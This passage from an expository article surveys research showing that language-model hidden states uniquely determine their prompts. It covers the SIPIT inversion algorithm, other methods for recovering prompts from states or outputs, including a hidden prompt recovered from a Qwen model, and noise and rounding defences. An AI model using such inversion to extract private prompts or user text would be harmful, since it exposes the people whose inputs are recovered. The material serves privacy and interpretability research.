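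Two of their other tests isolate the current token. In one, they took ten prompts with very similar states and added every token in the vocabulary to the end of each. For Gemma-3-1B this gave about 34 billion pairs per prompt, and again they found no collisions. In the other, they added 1,000 different tokens to the end of each of 100 prompts and ran them through GPT-2 small. The distance between the two closest states, averaged over the prompts, was 1.85 after the first layer, 2.50 after the sixth and 4.64 after the twelfth.

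So different tokens still produce clearly different states after GPT-2's first layer. But these distances are also raw, so if GPT-2's state vectors get long enough with depth, the states for different tokens could be getting closer together relative to their length.

A state can retain information beyond the current and predicted tokens. In a further test, Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog. Every prompt ended in "lazy", and the next token was always "dog", but the last-layer states in Llama-3.1-8B were all at least 6.2 apart.

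### Recovering the exact text

Since each prompt has its own hidden states, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer.

The SIPIT paper's example has a vocabulary of three letters, a, b and c, and a hidden prompt "a b". The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and finds that only "a" reproduces it. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" reproduces the second state. In a real model, trying tokens in random order is slow, so SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first.

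In a test on GPT-2 small, SIPIT correctly recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. Ninety of the prompts were meaningful sentences and ten were random tokens. Recovery took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with more than an hour for trying tokens in random order. In a separate test on prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, recovery took only slightly longer from the deepest layers than from the first.

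SIPIT uses the states at all positions to recover the prompt one token at a time, so a 20-token prompt takes at most 20 × 50,257 attempts, or about a million. Someone with only the last state would face about 10^94 possible prompts of that length. The last state still determines the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient recovery method to future work.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a different search on GPT-2 small, using last-layer states from ten-token prompts. For each position, they adjusted an artificial embedding until the model came close to reproducing the state, then looked for a real token nearby. With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens, this recovered 66.9 percent of prompts exactly. Doubling the adjustments and allowing 10,000 candidates raised the figure to 97.5 percent.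 In a comparison on the same 100 prompts, these two settings recovered 73 and 96 percent, while SIPIT recovered all of them and was at least 27 times faster.

SIPIT recovered the same prompts perfectly from the same kind of states, so the errors came from the search. They were also easy to detect, because the model reproduced the states almost exactly when every token was right, while the mismatch for a wrong reconstruction was about ten billion times larger by the end of a prompt. Most errors involved common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to common words being crowded together in the embedding matrix, which makes it easy to pick a neighbour by mistake. A method can therefore recover rare words better than common ones even when the states identify both perfectly.

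### A prompt can be present and still very hard to find

SIPIT works even if the states don't resemble the tokens, because it can use the whole model to check which token produces the observed state.

Even the model's final prediction identifies the prompt in this sense. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to next-token probabilities. Two prompts might both make "jazz" the most likely next word, but their full lists of probabilities will almost surely differ.

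We therefore can't use injectivity to determine whether a model moves from input to output abruptly or gradually. It holds at the first layer, where the state may still look like the input token, and at the last, where the state has become a prediction. The theorem would hold whether the model changed entirely in one layer or a little in each of 48 layers.

Hu and colleagues also show that a prompt can be identifiable in theory but hard to recover in practice. They told a Qwen model in a hidden prompt that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. In theory, with enough of these sequences, the original prompt would explain them better than any other. Yet seven standard search methods, given 20 attempts each, never produced a prompt that named the animal. Their own method named it in 18 of 20 attempts, but it produced paraphrases of the hidden prompt, not the exact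 wording.

### What "loss" can still mean

Injectivity rules out strict loss, where two inputs end up with the same state and can't be told apart. But a token can still become harder to read. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, make this distinction for image-recognition networks. They measured how much of the variation in each layer's input a decoder could recover from that layer's output. Among layers that combine neighbouring pixels, a linear decoder's score fell from about 1.0 at the first to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last in seven of nine networks.

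Those linear scores are only a lower limit on the total information present, because larger decoders kept recovering more from layers that compress their input. Spiridonov and colleagues relate these scores to V-information, which measures how much a given family of decoders can extract. Their results don't transfer directly to GPT-2, because many layers in the networks they studied set negative numbers to zero, which can destroy information outright.

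The distinction does transfer, and it resolves an apparent conflict with the earlier evidence. If the state at each layer determines its input token, the true mutual information between them is the same at every layer. A linear probe that gets worse with depth, or a cluster-based estimate that falls, must be measuring how accessible the token is. Accessibility can rise again if a later layer puts the same information into a format that a probe reads more easily. So the dip and partial recovery in Gemma's middle layers can occur without the model losing the token.

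Noise can also erase information when states are close together. If the two closest states in a layer are a distance m apart, von Strauss shows that injectivity holds as long as no state moves by more than m/2. Beyond that, two states could become identical. SIPIT has the same limit, with m measured between the states of different tokens that follow the same text.

Rounding is one source of such noise. When von Strauss rounded the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B to 8 bits per number, no prompts collided. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs did, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding used one scale for a whole layer, so a few very large numbers could make it too coarse for all the others. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the model's weights to 4 bits, but that is a gentler test because it changes how the model computes its states without rounding the states themselves.

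Random noise can hide a prompt completely. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested a method that recovered 94 percent of GPT-2 prompts exactly from clean states. The method recovered none when Bell added noise adjusted to how sensitive the prediction is to each number in the state. But none of the 1,536 noise settings tested gave even moderate protection against a well-informed attacker while leaving the predictions moderately intact.

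This suggests that the traces of a prompt are fairly robust and not confined to the last few decimal places. But the attacker had an easier task than SIPIT, because it only had to pick the right prompt from a list. Prompts of 32 or 64 tokens usually differ in many places, so telling them apart takes less precision than telling apart two versions that differ only in the last token.

Bell also compares the directions in which different prompts' states differ with the directions that most affect the prediction. On a scale where 1 means the two match exactly, five models scored between 0.33 and 0.77. Some differences between prompts therefore lie in directions that have little effect on the prediction. Someone with access to the full state could use those differences even if the model barely uses them.

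A token can also become unreadable at one position while remaining available at another. In a decoder, the theorem rules out strict loss even at a single position, but a probe or a later attention head may still be unable to pick out "Wars" from the merged state for "Star Wars". The theorem doesn't apply to masked models such as BERT, so strict loss at one position remains possible there. Neither case necessarily harms the model, because attention can still fetch the token from another position.
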